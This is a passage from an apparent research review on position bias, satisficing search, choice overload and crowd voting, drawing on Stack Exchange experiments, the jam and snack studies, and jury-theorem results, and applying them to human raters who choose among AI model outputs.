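Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2019), in a longer version of *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, ran such an experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Workers chose the most correct answer to each of ten questions from the Stack Exchange community for learners of English. For each question, they saw either the two oldest answers or the eight oldest, in random order. For 270 workers, the answers had no scores. For the other 228, each answer had an invented score, supposedly the number of people who had already chosen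 it, and the top answer always had the highest score. Some trials randomly mixed questions showing two answers with questions showing eight, while one trial in each condition was designed to show eight answers throughout. Workers' choices followed statistically similar patterns in the mixed and eight-answer trials.

Because the order was random, quality could not explain a preference for any position. Without scores, workers preferred the last answer when there were two and the first few when there were eight. The researchers could not explain the reversal. A general tendency to favour whatever one reads first would account for the result with eight answers but not with two.

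When the invented scores were visible, workers chose from the top half of the list 58% of the time with two answers and 68% with eight, compared with the 50% expected if position had no effect. This supports the claim that position bias grows with the number of answers. It also largely rules out the later-voter explanation, since the same pool of workers saw both list lengths.

As in the voting records, though, how much the advantage grew depends on how it is measured. With two answers, the one in first place received 58% of the choices and the one in second place 42%. If each further step down the list had reduced an answer's chances by the same proportion, the top four of eight would have received 78% of the choices, but they received 68%. The effect of each single place therefore seems to have weakened, even though the top half's total advantage increased.

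The scores appear to have influenced workers through the order of the answers, because an answer's score had no significant relation to how often workers chose it once the researchers allowed for position. Mouse movements, which roughly track where people look, gave a partial explanation. Workers moved the mouse over the top answer equally often with and without scores, but over later answers about 5% less often when scores were visible. Attention did not fully explain the preference for early answers. With eight answers, that preference was stronger than it would have been if workers had chosen answers in proportion to the time they spent on them. This comparison excludes choices of answers that the mouse had touched for less than a hundredth of a second, which were nearly 40% of the choices in the eight-answer conditions. The trends were the same when the researchers included them.

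To see whether paid workers behaved like real users, Burghardt and colleagues compared the workers' choices with votes on non-technical Stack Exchange boards, using 790,000 votes on questions with two answers and 43,000 on questions with eight. With two answers, each position received almost the same share of votes as in the experiment. With eight, real voters preferred the top answer more strongly than the workers did. Since the workers saw answers in an arbitrary order and the real voters saw them sorted by votes, the researchers concluded that position probably matters more than quality in most cases.

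That conclusion goes further than the comparison allows. In the experiment, good answers appeared equally often in every position, so any effect of quality cancels out when choices are counted by position. Workers who always picked the best answer would produce a flat line, and so would workers who picked at random. The graph therefore shows how much position mattered but does not measure the effect of quality. Similar graphs can also have different causes, and the stronger preference for the top answer in real lists of eight is what one would expect if that answer was often better.

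### The same answers stayed popular

To separate an answer's appeal from the effect of its position, Burghardt and colleagues averaged its share of choices over all the positions in which it appeared. They did this for the two oldest answers to each question, which workers in both the two-answer and eight-answer conditions saw. Answers that were popular in the two-answer condition also tended to be popular in the eight-answer condition, with a rank correlation of 0.74 when scores were visible and 0.58 when they were not.

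This is the most direct evidence in either study on whether a longer list destroys the crowd's judgement, and it suggests not. People were still drawn to something about the text of the answers, presumably how good they seemed, despite the extra reading and the stronger position bias. The correlations are below 1, but some of the shortfall must be chance, because each answer in the eight-answer conditions received only about 20 choices on average. The correlation between the conditions with and without scores was 0.67 for two answers and 0.80 for eight, so changing the number of answers affected their popularity about as much as adding or removing meaningless scores did.

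However, the ten questions supply only 20 such answers, and with so few, a correlation of 0.58 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8. Popular answers may also be wrong, since workers may share a weakness for, say, confident-sounding explanations. A stable ranking also doesn't show that individual workers chose as well from eight answers as from two. Showing that would require expert marks for the answers and a comparison with the fixed-skill baseline, and the experiment provided neither.

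When every worker sees a different order, position bias favours each answer about equally often and largely cancels out over many workers. On Stack Exchange, everyone who uses the default order sees the same answer first, so the bias adds up in that answer's favour. A crowd could therefore judge long lists quite well under random ordering and much less well on the real site. Burghardt and colleagues suggest that a site could shuffle new answers and hide their scores at first, then sort them only once it has enough votes to estimate their quality. Random ordering does not help in the same way when one person makes one choice, because no other votes cancel the bias.

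### What happened when the site changed its order

A change in how Stack Exchange ordered answers made it possible to test the effect of position on real voters. Until August 2009, the site listed answers with equal scores from oldest to newest, and after that it listed them in random order. Burghardt and colleagues compared about 200,000 Stack Overflow votes from before the change with about 2.8 million from after it. They used only votes for one of exactly two tied answers, cast before the asker had accepted any answer, so the main difference between the two periods was where the older answer appeared.

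Voters were up to 30% more likely, in relative terms, to choose the older of two answers when it always came first than when the order was random, and the advantage of coming first grew with the number of answers on the page. With 15 answers, the older one received about 45% of the votes when it was listed first and about 35% under random ordering. Since random ordering put it first half the time, it must have received about 25% when it came second. Moving up one place therefore raised its share from roughly 25% to 45%, with no change in content.

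An earlier analysis of the same change (Oktay, Taylor and Jensen, 2010) found no significant position bias. It apparently combined questions with different numbers of answers. Most questions have few answers, so an effect that is weak in short lists could easily disappear in such an average.

The same figures also suggest that quality mattered. When there were 15 answers, the older answer received less than half of the votes even though it had the advantage of being listed first. The newer answer had reached the same score in less time, so it may well have been the better of the two. Being listed second reduced its lead but did not reverse it. The figures also qualify the 2017 finding that the order of arrival hardly matters, since order may matter little across all answers but a good deal between two with equal scores.

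The comparison has some weaknesses. Stack Overflow was growing quickly, and its voters in 2014 were not the same people as in early 2009, although the conclusions held when the researchers looked only at the six months on either side of the change. The records give the day of each vote but not the hour, so the number of answers a voter saw is an estimate. Tied answers are also a special case, because position sways people more easily when two options seem equally good.

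### Later studies of position and votes

Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019) confirmed in *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* that position affects votes on Stack Exchange, but they criticised the usual way of measuring the effect. They argue that an ordinary regression cannot separate the effect of an answer's position from the effect of its unmeasured quality. A good answer collects early votes and rises up the page, then collects more votes because it is good. They therefore used instrumental variables, which here are factors meant to change an answer's early votes and position without changing its quality. They chose how soon the answer arrived and whether it was the first, second or third.

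On three sites, covering English usage, mathematics and personal computing, this method gave a position effect up to 1.9 times as large as ordinary regression did. Ordinary regression also overstated the influence of earlier votes by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3. Position bias may therefore be stronger than earlier regression estimates. But the method works only if an answer's arrival time is unrelated to its quality after accounting for the writer's reputation, and nobody can test that assumption with these data. The preference for newer answers among ties gives some reason to doubt it. The model also left out the number of answers, so it cannot show whether position bias grows with that number.

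Burghardt, Hogg and colleagues (2020), in *Origins of Algorithmic Instabilities in Crowdsourced Ranking*, returned to Mechanical Turk with questions whose answers they could score, such as the number of dots in a picture. Nearly 1,200 workers each chose between two numerical answers. They slightly preferred the first answer, which received 52% of the choices, or 59% when a label falsely called it the most popular. The earlier preference for the last of two answers did not recur, so it may have been specific to the first set of questions.

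Because quality was measurable, the researchers could separate it from position. In their model, a share r of choices is random. Of the rest, a share p goes to the first answer whatever it is, and the remainder goes to whichever answer is nearer to the worker's own estimate. If s is the proportion of people whose estimate is nearer to the first answer, then

P(first) = r/2 + (1 − r)(p + (1 − p)s)

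Without the label, the best-fitting values were r = 0.28 and p = 0.05. With it, r fell to 0.08 and p rose to 0.21. In both conditions, about a fifth of the choices were made for reasons other than quality.

The model also shows when a site that ranks answers by votes can permanently rank a worse answer first. If the worse answer gets to the top by luck, the better one is sure to overtake it only if it wins a majority of votes from second place. For that to happen, the proportion of people who would favour it on its merits must exceed 1/(2(1 − p)), which is 53% when p is 0.05 and 63% when p is 0.21. Below this threshold, the worse answer can stay on top, and in simulations it sometimes did so even after 20,000 votes.

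The experiment never offered more than two answers, so it doesn't test the effect of adding more. But the gap in quality between the two best answers tends to narrow as a list grows, so it should fall below the threshold more often. An answer other than the best would then get the most votes more often, though it would usually be only slightly worse.

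## How people search and choose when there are many options

Burghardt and colleagues suspected that voters on long Stack Exchange pages were satisficing, or settling for an answer that seemed good enough, instead of reading every answer. They had only voting data, and a vote for the third of fifteen answers looks the same whether the voter read three answers or all fifteen. Economists and psychologists have studied both behaviors in laboratories, where they can record which options people examine and sometimes know which one is best.

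### When to stop looking

The economist Herbert Simon proposed in 1955 that people examine options one at a time and stop at the first one that reaches a satisfactory level. He considered this a rule of thumb that works tolerably well in many situations. In 1961, another economist, George Stigler, argued that a shopper comparing prices should ask another seller only if the expected saving is worth the trouble. Stigler's shopper decides in advance how many sellers to ask. In later models, the shopper decides again after each price, and the best policy is then to accept the first price that meets a threshold, much as in Simon's rule.

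A small example shows where the threshold comes from. Suppose every option is worth $0, $5 or $10 with equal probability, and examining one costs $1. Someone who has already found a $5 option has a one-in-three chance of gaining another $5 from the next one, an average gain of $1.67, so it pays to continue. If examining an option cost $2, the $5 option would be good enough. In general, the threshold r is the value at which one more look just pays for itself:

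∫ᵣ^∞ (z − r) f(z) dz = c

Here f is the probability density of an option's value z, and c is the cost of examining an option. The number of options does not appear in the equation because every unexamined option has the same distribution of possible values and the same cost to examine, however many remain.

*Search and Satisficing* (Caplin, Dean and Martin, 2011) tested this model with options whose values followed an exponential distribution with a mean of $4, so most were worth little and a few were worth a lot. The left side of the equation is then 4e^(−r/4). If examining an option costs 50 cents, the threshold is $8.32, and one option in eight is worth more than that. With an endless supply of options, a person using this threshold examines eight on average and ends up with $12.32, or $8.32 after costs. Stigler's shopper, who decides in advance how many options to examine, would also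 examine eight but would average only $10.87, or $6.87 after costs, because the shopper can't stop early after finding a good option or continue after finding only poor ones.

If the supply is limited and nothing exceeds the threshold, a person examines every option and takes the best one. The next table applies the $8.32 threshold to three different set sizes.

| Options | Average number examined | Value of the pick | Value of the best | Picks the best |
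|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.9 | $10.80 | $11.72 | 80% |
| 20 | 7.4 | $11.97 | $14.39 | 53% |
| 40 | 8.0 | $12.30 | $17.11 | 25% |

This person never misjudges an option and would always find the best one by examining them all, so stopping early causes the entire fall in accuracy from 80% to 25%. The picks still improve as options are added, but they can't average more than $12.32, however long the list. A selector who judged every option with some error would do worse on short lists but have no such ceiling.

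### Finding the largest sum

In the experiment, each option was an amount of money, written in words as a sum with either three or seven additions and subtractions. Twenty-two students made 657 choices from sets of 10, 20 or 40 options, with no time limit. They had seen a graph of the distribution of values, so they knew how good an option could be. The researchers paid each student the value of the options they chose in two random rounds.

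The table gives the results and the threshold that best fitted the students' decisions to stop or continue. The last column, calculated from the distribution of values, shows how often a person who stopped at that threshold and made no other mistake would miss the best option.

| Operations in each sum | Options | Missed the best | Average loss | Estimated threshold | Misses due to the threshold alone |
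|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 7% | $0.41 | $10.05 | 10% |
| 3 | 20 | 22% | $1.10 | $11.73 | 16% |
| 3 | 40 | 29% | $2.30 | $16.38 | 8% |
| 7 | 10 | 24% | $1.69 | $8.41 | 20% |
| 7 | 20 | 56% | $4.00 | $8.39 | 46% |
| 7 | 40 | 65% | $7.12 | $10.39 | 54% |

As the number of options grew, students missed the best one more often and fell short of it by more money. Making the sums harder raised the error rate almost as much as going from ten options to forty. Students missed the best of ten hard sums 24% of the time and the best of forty easy ones 29% of the time.

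Although losses were larger with more options, students seem to have ended up with at least as much money. If the best options were worth what the distribution predicts on average, the value of students' picks rose from about $11 with ten options to $15 with forty when the sums were easy, and stayed at about $10 when they were hard. These estimates are rough, because the researchers used only twelve sets of values for each size and the best options were apparently worth somewhat more than predicted.

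To see how people searched, Caplin and colleagues had another 76 students keep their favourite option selected as they went along. Payment depended on the option selected at a random, unannounced moment within two minutes, so students had a reason to switch as soon as they found a better one. With easy sums, at least 94% of switches were consistent with always moving to a higher amount. With hard sums the figure was 82% to 86%, and it did not fall as the set grew. Students who found a valuable option first tended to finish quickly, while those who made several switches took much longer. This is the pattern expected if people stop once they find an option above a certain value, and it counts against their searching for a fixed time. A single threshold for each type of set correctly described 78% to 90% of the decisions to stop or continue.

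The threshold rose with the size of the set, contrary to the model. Caplin and colleagues suggest that people may search too much in large sets, or that they bring a habit from everyday life, where looking at more options helps them learn what is available. The habit was useful here, because if the threshold for hard sums had stayed at about $8.40, students who made no other mistakes would have missed the best of forty options about three quarters of the time.

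Stopping at a threshold explains most of the misses with hard sums, but not with forty easy ones. A threshold of $16.38 is so high that a person would usually examine the whole set and miss the best option only 8% of the time, but students missed it 29% of the time. Some students probably had much lower thresholds than the average, and others may have skipped options or miscalculated. Among students who generally worked down the screen, 92% of selections from easy sets were consistent with having checked every option above the one they chose. In hard sets only about 58% were, which suggests that these students passed over some sums without working them out.

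### Unexamined options or faulty judgement

Caplin and colleagues also fitted a model in which students examined every option but misjudged its value, and let the size of the errors differ between types of set. The standard deviation of the fitted errors rose from $1.90 with ten easy options to $3.57 with forty, and from $3.34 to $6.50 with hard ones. It would have stayed about the same if skill had been constant, so accuracy fell by much more than the fixed-skill baseline predicts. Because the values followed an exponential distribution, the best option led the second best by an average of about $4 at every set size. The students therefore did not face the shrinking gap between top options that makes it harder to choose among many outputs from one AI model.

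Even with errors that large, the model could not reproduce what people did. When students chose among forty hard options in the second experiment, the model predicted that they would miss the best option 44% of the time and lose $2.48 on average. They missed it 81% of the time and lost $8.30. The model also predicted far more switches to worse options than the students made. Since the students rarely switched to a worse option but often missed the best one, they probably had not looked at every option.

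The order in which people search affects whether they find the best option. About half of the 76 students worked from the top of the screen to the bottom, and they were less likely to find the best option when it was further down. In a third experiment, each set of twenty sums included short and long ones. People tended to do the short ones first, although the researchers had told them that length was unrelated to value.

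### Three seconds to choose a snack

Caplin and colleagues used people's selections to infer which options they had examined. An eye tracker records this more directly. In *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure*, Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked the eyes of 41 hungry students as they chose among pictures of 4, 9 or 16 familiar snacks. The students had already rated each snack from −5 to 5, so the best option in each set was the one the student had rated highest. They had three seconds to choose, and at the end they could eat the snack they had chosen in one randomly selected round.

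What the paper calls "choice efficiency" is the same measure as recovery.

| Snacks shown | Snacks looked at | Chose the best one they had seen | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.3 | 76% | 71% |
| 9 | 4.9 | 73% | 58% |
| 16 | 5.5 | 69% | 50% |

When the set grew from 4 to 16 snacks, students looked at only about two more. They searched for a little longer and spent slightly less time on each snack, but not enough to cover the twelve extra pictures. The chance that they saw their favourite during the initial search fell from 68% to 43%. The snacks they looked at were only slightly better than average, so they could not have spotted their favourite first and gone straight to it.

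The students remained about as good at judging the snacks they saw when there were more to choose from. Someone who picks the best of 3.3 options 76% of the time would, with constant skill, pick the best of 5.5 roughly 65% to 69% of the time, depending on how much the other options vary in quality. The students did so 69% of the time, so the larger number of options is about enough to explain the small decline. Recovery, however, fell from 71% to 50%, when it should stay roughly constant if people look at every option and their skill does not change. Most of that fall seems to come from snacks the students didn't have time to look at.

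Memory may also have contributed. Students chose the best snack they had seen 83% of the time when it was the last new one they looked at, but only 38% of the time when they had looked at four others since. Part of this difference may arise because people often stop looking right after finding something they like. But recovery also fell from 78% to 66% when counting only rounds in which the student had seen the best snack, which suggests that finding it again on a crowded screen was sometimes difficult.

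As in the experiment with sums, lower recovery did not mean a worse result. If students' ratings were roughly normally distributed, the snack they chose was better than average by 0.73 standard deviations in sets of four, 0.86 in sets of nine and 0.88 in sets of sixteen. Larger sets contain several good snacks, so a person who sees only a third of the set will probably see a good one.

Reutskaja and colleagues found that a hybrid model fitted the students' behaviour better than a strict threshold. In this model, the chance of stopping increases with both time and the value of the best snack seen so far. Within the first two seconds, the chance that students stopped after looking at a snack rose gradually with its value and never exceeded 50%, even for their favourites. Averaging over people with different thresholds could explain the gradual rise, but not why it ended at 50%.

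Where people looked first strongly affected what they chose. They started at the centre of the screen, and with nine snacks they were about 60% more likely to choose the middle one than the average snack. Recovery was 91% when the best snacks happened to be in the places where a student usually looked, and 30% when the worst ones were there. This gap is much larger than the effect of going from 4 snacks to 16.

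### The jam study and attempts to repeat it

Researchers who study choice overload examine whether having more options leaves people worse off or less willing to choose at all. In the best-known study, published in 2000, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting table in an upscale grocery store with either 6 or 24 unusual jams. Everyone who approached received a coupon for a dollar off. The larger display attracted more people, but only 3% of them bought a jam, compared with 30% at the smaller display.

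Iyengar and Lepper also had people choose a chocolate from a selection of either 6 or 30. Those who chose from 30 enjoyed choosing more but found it harder and more frustrating. They rated their chocolate 5.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 6.3 for those who chose from 6. When offered payment, 12% of those who chose from 30 took a box of chocolates instead of money, compared with 48% of those who chose from 6.

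*Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) is a meta-analysis of 50 published and unpublished experiments with 5,036 participants. The experiments compared small sets of options, averaging seven, with large sets, averaging 34. Across 63 comparisons, the average effect was 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.12), with positive numbers indicating overload. The jam study had an effect of 0.77 and the chocolate study 0.88.

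Replications of the original studies gave little support for an effect that large. When Scheibehenne repeated the jam study with 504 people in an upscale German supermarket, the effect was 0.02. Scheibehenne's doctoral thesis, *The Effect of Having Too Much Choice* (2008), covers three such replications with 850 participants in total, and none found overload. Six further experiments ruled out most of the conditions that might have explained when overload occurs. The meta-analysis also found larger effects in journal articles than in unpublished work, and smaller effects in more recent studies. Both patterns suggest that striking early results were more likely to be published.

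### How opposite effects can average to zero

An average of zero could mean that extra options rarely matter, or that they help some people about as much as they harm others. Scheibehenne and colleagues estimated that the true effects vary between studies with a variance of 0.12 (a standard deviation of about 0.35). If these effects are normally distributed, about 30% of studies have a true overload effect above 0.2, and about 26% have a true benefit above 0.2. However, excluding the six highest and six lowest results removed most of this variation and left the average at zero. Extra options may therefore have had little effect in most of the studies and a large effect in only a few.

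Some of the opposite effects depend on whether people know what they want. In three experiments by Alexander Chernev, larger sets were worse for people without a clear idea of what they wanted (effects between 0.47 and 0.72) and better for people with one (between −0.28 and −0.36). In an experiment with equal numbers of both, the overall effect would have been only 0.1 to 0.2.

Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, combined 99 observations from 7,202 participants. They found that overload is more likely when the options are complex (for instance, when none is clearly better than the rest), when the task is difficult (as it is under time pressure), when people don't know their own preferences, and when they mainly want to avoid effort. After taking these four conditions into account, they found a significant overall effect, which they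 present as contrary to the earlier meta-analysis by Scheibehenne and colleagues. The two results may be compatible, because the adjusted effect applies to a particular mixture of conditions, which may differ from the mixture in the studies that Scheibehenne and colleagues averaged.

Opposite results can also arise if people benefit from extra options up to a point and suffer beyond it. Nearly all the experiments compared one small set with one large one, which can't show a rise followed by a fall. Suppose satisfaction falls off equally on either side of an ideal number of options, and a researcher compares 6 with 24. If the ideal number is 10, the researcher finds overload. If it is 20, more options seem better. If it is 15, the researcher finds no difference, even though both groups would have been happier with 15.

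Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens*, conclude from mathematical analysis and simulations that the conflicting results in the literature are likely only if satisfaction rises and then falls as the number of options grows, and if the peak moves substantially from one situation to another. For example, satisfaction could peak at a larger number of options for people who know the products well. A moving peak would also explain why Scheibehenne and colleagues found no curve when they plotted the effects against the size of the larger set, since a plot that combines many different peaks can look flat. However, Zhang and Xu inferred this from experiments with other aims. Experiments that compare many set sizes under the same conditions would test it more directly.

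### What the overload studies measured

Even a reliable overload effect would not show that people choose less accurately from larger sets. The jam study's main result concerns whether people bought jam, not how well they chose. The few who bought from the display of 24 may have chosen very well. Regret is also a poor measure of accuracy, because it depends partly on the options a person gave up. The second-best option tends to be better in a larger set, so a person can choose well and still have more to regret.

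Satisfaction is a closer measure of how well people chose, especially with chocolates, where the best choice depends mostly on the chooser's own enjoyment. But larger sets may raise people's expectations, which would lower their ratings of the same chocolate. People may also include their irritation with the task when they rate what they chose. Iyengar and Lepper did measure one kind of performance, the quality of students' essays, which was lower when students had more topics to choose from. This result doesn't show whether the students picked the wrong topics or had less time or enthusiasm left for writing.

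Nobody can compare these outcomes with a fixed-skill baseline, because the researchers didn't know which option was best for each person. The experiments with sums and snacks are stronger evidence, since both had a known best option and required people to choose. In both, accuracy fell by more than it would have if skill had stayed constant, mainly because people left more of the options unexamined.

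### A rater who has to choose

A paid rater comparing AI outputs is more like the student with a list of sums than the shopper at the jam table. The rater usually can't leave without choosing, so there is no direct equivalent to the fall in purchases, although a rater who would have left might make a hasty pick instead. The rater's satisfaction with the chosen output matters little, because somebody else will use it. Written criteria may also reduce the uncertainty about preferences that seems to cause overload among shoppers.

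The tendency to stop early does carry over to raters, and a flat fee could make it worse. The students kept the full value of whatever they chose. Suppose examining each output costs a rater the same 50 cents in effort, but the rater cares about only a share s of the output's value. For the experiment's distribution, the equation for the threshold r becomes 4s × e^(−r/4) = 0.50. With s = 1, the rater examines eight outputs on average, and with s = ½, four. With s = ⅛, the threshold is zero and the rater takes the first output. Real raters have other reasons to be careful, such as spot checks, the prospect of more work and conscientiousness, but few gain much from finding the best output instead of a good one.

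Some evidence suggests that incentives of this kind matter. Students who had two minutes and received the value of their final choice missed the best option 39.5% of the time on average, compared with 43.6% when the payment depended on their selection at a random moment, which made later effort less likely to count. The time limit had an effect of similar size, since students without one missed the best option 33.7% of the time.

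Length and difficulty should also matter for raters. Reading an AI output can take minutes, far longer than looking at a picture of a snack, and a rater checking sixteen outputs may forget the details of the third by the end. If raters read short outputs first, as the students did with short sums, a long output could lose because nobody reached it. The ratings would then favour short outputs because of the reading order, even if raters had no preference about length.

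The comparison is also weaker because a rater may read an entire proof or medical answer and still misjudge it. A student who worked out a sum correctly knew exactly what it was worth, and the students who chose snacks knew their own tastes. Adding outputs therefore affects a rater's accuracy in two ways, because the rater leaves more of them unread and has more chances to be misled by the ones they do read. Researchers cannot tell these effects apart using only the final choice, but a record of which outputs the rater opened, and for how long, could help.

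## How groups of human raters choose among many ideas or outputs

Organisations seldom rely on a single rater for important choices. They collect votes or scores from many people and take the overall winner, which can remove much of each person's error. How much error this removes depends on the number of candidates and on whether the raters make the same mistakes.

### What adding up votes repairs

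The classic result is the jury theorem of Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. If independent voters are each more likely than not to choose the better of two options, a majority vote is even more likely to choose it, and the majority's chance of being right approaches 100% as the number of voters grows.

*Epistemic Democracy* (List and Goodin, 2001) extended the theorem to plurality voting among any number of options, where each person votes for one option and the one with the most votes wins. If each voter is more likely to choose the best option than any other single option, the best option is the most likely to win, and its chance of winning approaches certainty as voters are added.

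The proof compares pairs of possible results. Let A be the best option and B any other, and suppose each voter chooses A with probability p and B with probability q. If B wins with b votes and A gets a votes, swapping their totals gives a result in which A wins. The new result is (p/q)ᵇ⁻ᵃ times as likely as the old one, which is more than 1 because p is greater than q and b is greater than a. Each result in which B wins is therefore paired with a more likely one in which A wins, so A is more likely than B to win overall.

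Voters can therefore be wrong most of the time individually and still choose well as a group. In one of List and Goodin's examples, each voter has a 30% chance of choosing the best of five options, a 20% chance of choosing each of three others and a 10% chance of choosing the last. The best option wins outright 36% of the time with 11 voters, 65% with 51, 81% with 101 and 98% with 301.

Real crowds also do better than most of their members, though by a smaller margin. In *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale*, Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019) collected over 500,000 answers to 1,000 questions in 50 subjects. They took the crowd's answer to be the most popular choice for multiple-choice questions and the median for numerical ones. On average, the crowd's answer to a question was more accurate than about 65% of individual answers. Over all twenty questions in a subject, the crowd did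 better than about 85% of individuals, because even the best individuals occasionally did badly and the crowd rarely did.

### Why more options need more voters

Suppose each voter chooses the best option with probability p and a particular rival with probability q. The number of voters needed for a 97.5% chance that the best option finishes ahead of that rival is approximately

N = 1.96² × (p + q − (p − q)²) / (p − q)²

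N is about 92 with two options and a 60 to 40 split, and about 475 with twelve options when the best gets 12% of the votes and each of the others gets 8%. Voters favour the best option over each rival by three to two in both cases. But with twelve options, only a fifth of them vote for either the best option or a given rival, and the other votes do not help to separate those two.

The best option also has to beat all eleven other options. With 475 voters it does so roughly 86% of the time, and raising that to 97.5% takes about 900 voters.

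This increase can happen without voters becoming less skilled. When the exponential formula used to train reward models is extended to more candidates, the ratio between two options' chances stays constant, so a 60 to 40 split becomes exactly these twelve shares. If errors were normally distributed instead, the same voter would choose the best of twelve about 14% of the time, and it would take about 200 voters to separate the best option from one rival. The number of raters to hire therefore depends heavily on how their errors are distributed.

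Asking each voter for more than a first choice also helps. List and Goodin compared several voting rules with 51 voters and three options. Each voter had a 40% chance of ranking the best option first and a 30% chance of ranking each of the others first. Plurality voting picked the best option 67% of the time. The Borda count, which gives points according to rank, picked it 76% of the time, and the Coombs system, which repeatedly removes the option that most voters rank last, picked it 78% of the time. The comparison depends on an assumption about how voters order their lower choices, and it counts ties as failures.

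List and Goodin conclude that the choice of voting rule matters little in a large electorate, but their conclusion doesn't cover a panel of five or ten raters. The better rules also require each rater to rank every output, which is a lot of work when there are twelve long ones.

### Mistakes that voters share

Adding up votes cancels errors only if they differ from voter to voter. Suppose each voter has a 35% chance of choosing the best answer, which is second on the page, and a 40% chance of choosing the worse answer above it, which benefits from coming first. Adding voters then makes the mistake more likely. The worse answer finishes ahead of the best one about 70% of the time with 100 voters and about 96% of the time with 1,000.

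Position effects can be much larger than this in long lists. In *Leveraging Position Bias to Improve Peer Recommendation*, Lerman and Hogg (2014) asked workers on Mechanical Turk to vote for the interesting stories in a list of 100 science stories. A story at the top got about five times as much attention as one lower down. The stories' appeal varied by a factor of only about four, as measured by their votes when every worker saw a different order. A dull story at the top could therefore get more votes than the best story in the middle. When everyone saw the same order, the votes differed widely from the stories' appeal.

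Shuffling the list lets position effects cancel over many voters, as in the Mechanical Turk experiment with Stack Exchange answers, but it doesn't remove a shared preference for some feature of the candidates. In *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations*, Chen and Jiao (2026) asked 50 people to choose their favourite from grids of eight posters in random positions. The researchers made the posters by hand to imitate the grids that image generators produce, and varied them from sparse to busy. When a grid covered the whole range, people chose one of the two posters in the middle of that range 56% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

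When the posters were all similar, the figure was 34%. Chen and Jiao conclude that variety strengthens the preference for middle options, but their counting may exaggerate the difference because the similar sets contained four posters at the midpoint of the scale and only two of them counted as central.

A group with this preference would almost always choose a moderate design from a varied set, and generating more unusual designs would not change the result much. Neither figure shows that people chose badly, since there is no correct favourite poster.

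### When voters can see earlier votes

Votes are not independent if people can see how others have voted. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested this with 14,341 visitors to a website that offered 48 unknown songs. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands, while others also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers divided the second group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero, so they could watch the same market develop eight times.

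In all eight worlds, popular songs took a larger share of downloads than they did among visitors who saw no download counts, and which songs became popular varied more from world to world. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them over a grid. The researchers measured a song's quality by its popularity among visitors who saw no counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. Displaying the counts therefore made the winner harder to predict, though it was unlikely to be a terrible song.

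False counts can have the same effect. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a later experiment with 12,207 participants, reversed the songs' apparent popularity, and for most songs the false popularity became real over time.

The second music experiment combined the effects of the displayed counts and the order of the list. Hogg and Lerman (2014), in *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals*, separated them using the same kind of list of science stories. Displayed vote counts affected a story's popularity about half as much as its position or its content did. People who saw the counts opened fewer stories to read in full but voted for 66% of those they opened, compared with 50% for people who didn't see counts. Some of that rise could come from opening better stories, but Hogg and Lerman conclude that the counts also changed people's preferences.

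When a list is ordered by votes, items that get early votes by luck can stay near the top. When Lerman and Hogg ordered stories this way, the order hardly changed after the first 50 or so users. They ran the experiment twice with different people, and among the most appealing quarter of the stories, votes in the two runs were not significantly correlated. Moving a story to the top whenever it received a vote gave more consistent results that followed appeal more closely.

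Ordering stories by votes still gave readers a better page than a random order. For most readers, at least 40% of the first twenty stories were among the most appealing fifth, compared with about 20% in a random order. A site that wants to entertain its readers should therefore make different choices from a company that wants to identify its best candidate. Stack Exchange tries to serve both purposes with the same votes.

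Which earlier answers people see also matters. Simoiu and colleagues showed some participants the leading answers so far, and the crowd became less accurate. Showing participants the three most recent answers, or three from the most confident people, made little difference.

### Choosing among ideas in a contest

Companies that invite the public to submit ideas may receive hundreds. According to *When Crowds Give You Lemons* (2018), the usual crowd voting methods don't separate excellent ideas from mediocre ones, and they lead voters to give all their attention to some ideas and neglect others. The paper proposes having voters mark the worst ideas instead of the best.

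Klein and Garcia (2015), in *High-Speed Idea Filtering with the Bag of Lemons*, compared three ways of filtering ideas. Members of a university laboratory judged 48 ideas for making it more productive, 19 of which an expert committee had already identified as good. One group of about twenty people rated every idea from 1 to 5. Another distributed ten "stars" among the ideas they thought most likely to be excellent, and a third distributed ten "lemons" among those they thought least likely to be. All three groups could earn money for accuracy.

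| Method | Accuracy | Minutes per rater |
|---|---|---|
| Ten lemons for the worst ideas | 0.89 | 24 |
| Rating every idea | 0.74 | 75 |
| Ten stars for the best ideas | 0.62 | 25 |

Accuracy here is AUC, this time for telling the good ideas from the rest, so guessing would give 0.5. Klein and Garcia's explanation is that an excellent idea has to be feasible, valuable and affordable, while one serious fault is enough to rule an idea out. Someone who knows only about costs can recognise an idea that is too expensive, even if they can't say which idea is best. A varied group can therefore find most of the faults.

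The experiment was small, and its task was to keep 19 of 48 ideas, which is much easier than finding the single best one. Lemons probably help less with finding the best idea, because an outstanding idea and a merely sound one may both receive none. They seem more useful for making a shortlist that someone then reads carefully. All three groups saw the same 48 ideas, so the experiment doesn't show how any of the methods would perform with more.

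In the study, raters who scored every idea took about 94 seconds per idea. At that speed, each rater would need 13 hours for a contest with 500 ideas. Raters given lemons spent 30 seconds per idea if they read them all, but they may have skipped some. Organisers can divide a large set among many raters, but then an idea's score depends partly on how generous its raters were.

### Formats for judging model outputs

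People who judge language-model outputs often compare two at a time, and much of the work is reading. In *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, raters spent about 180 seconds on each pair of responses. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), which used difficult questions and long responses, a simple comparison took 419 seconds. Also asking raters to mark the passages they liked and disliked added only 9% to the time, presumably because they had already read both responses closely.

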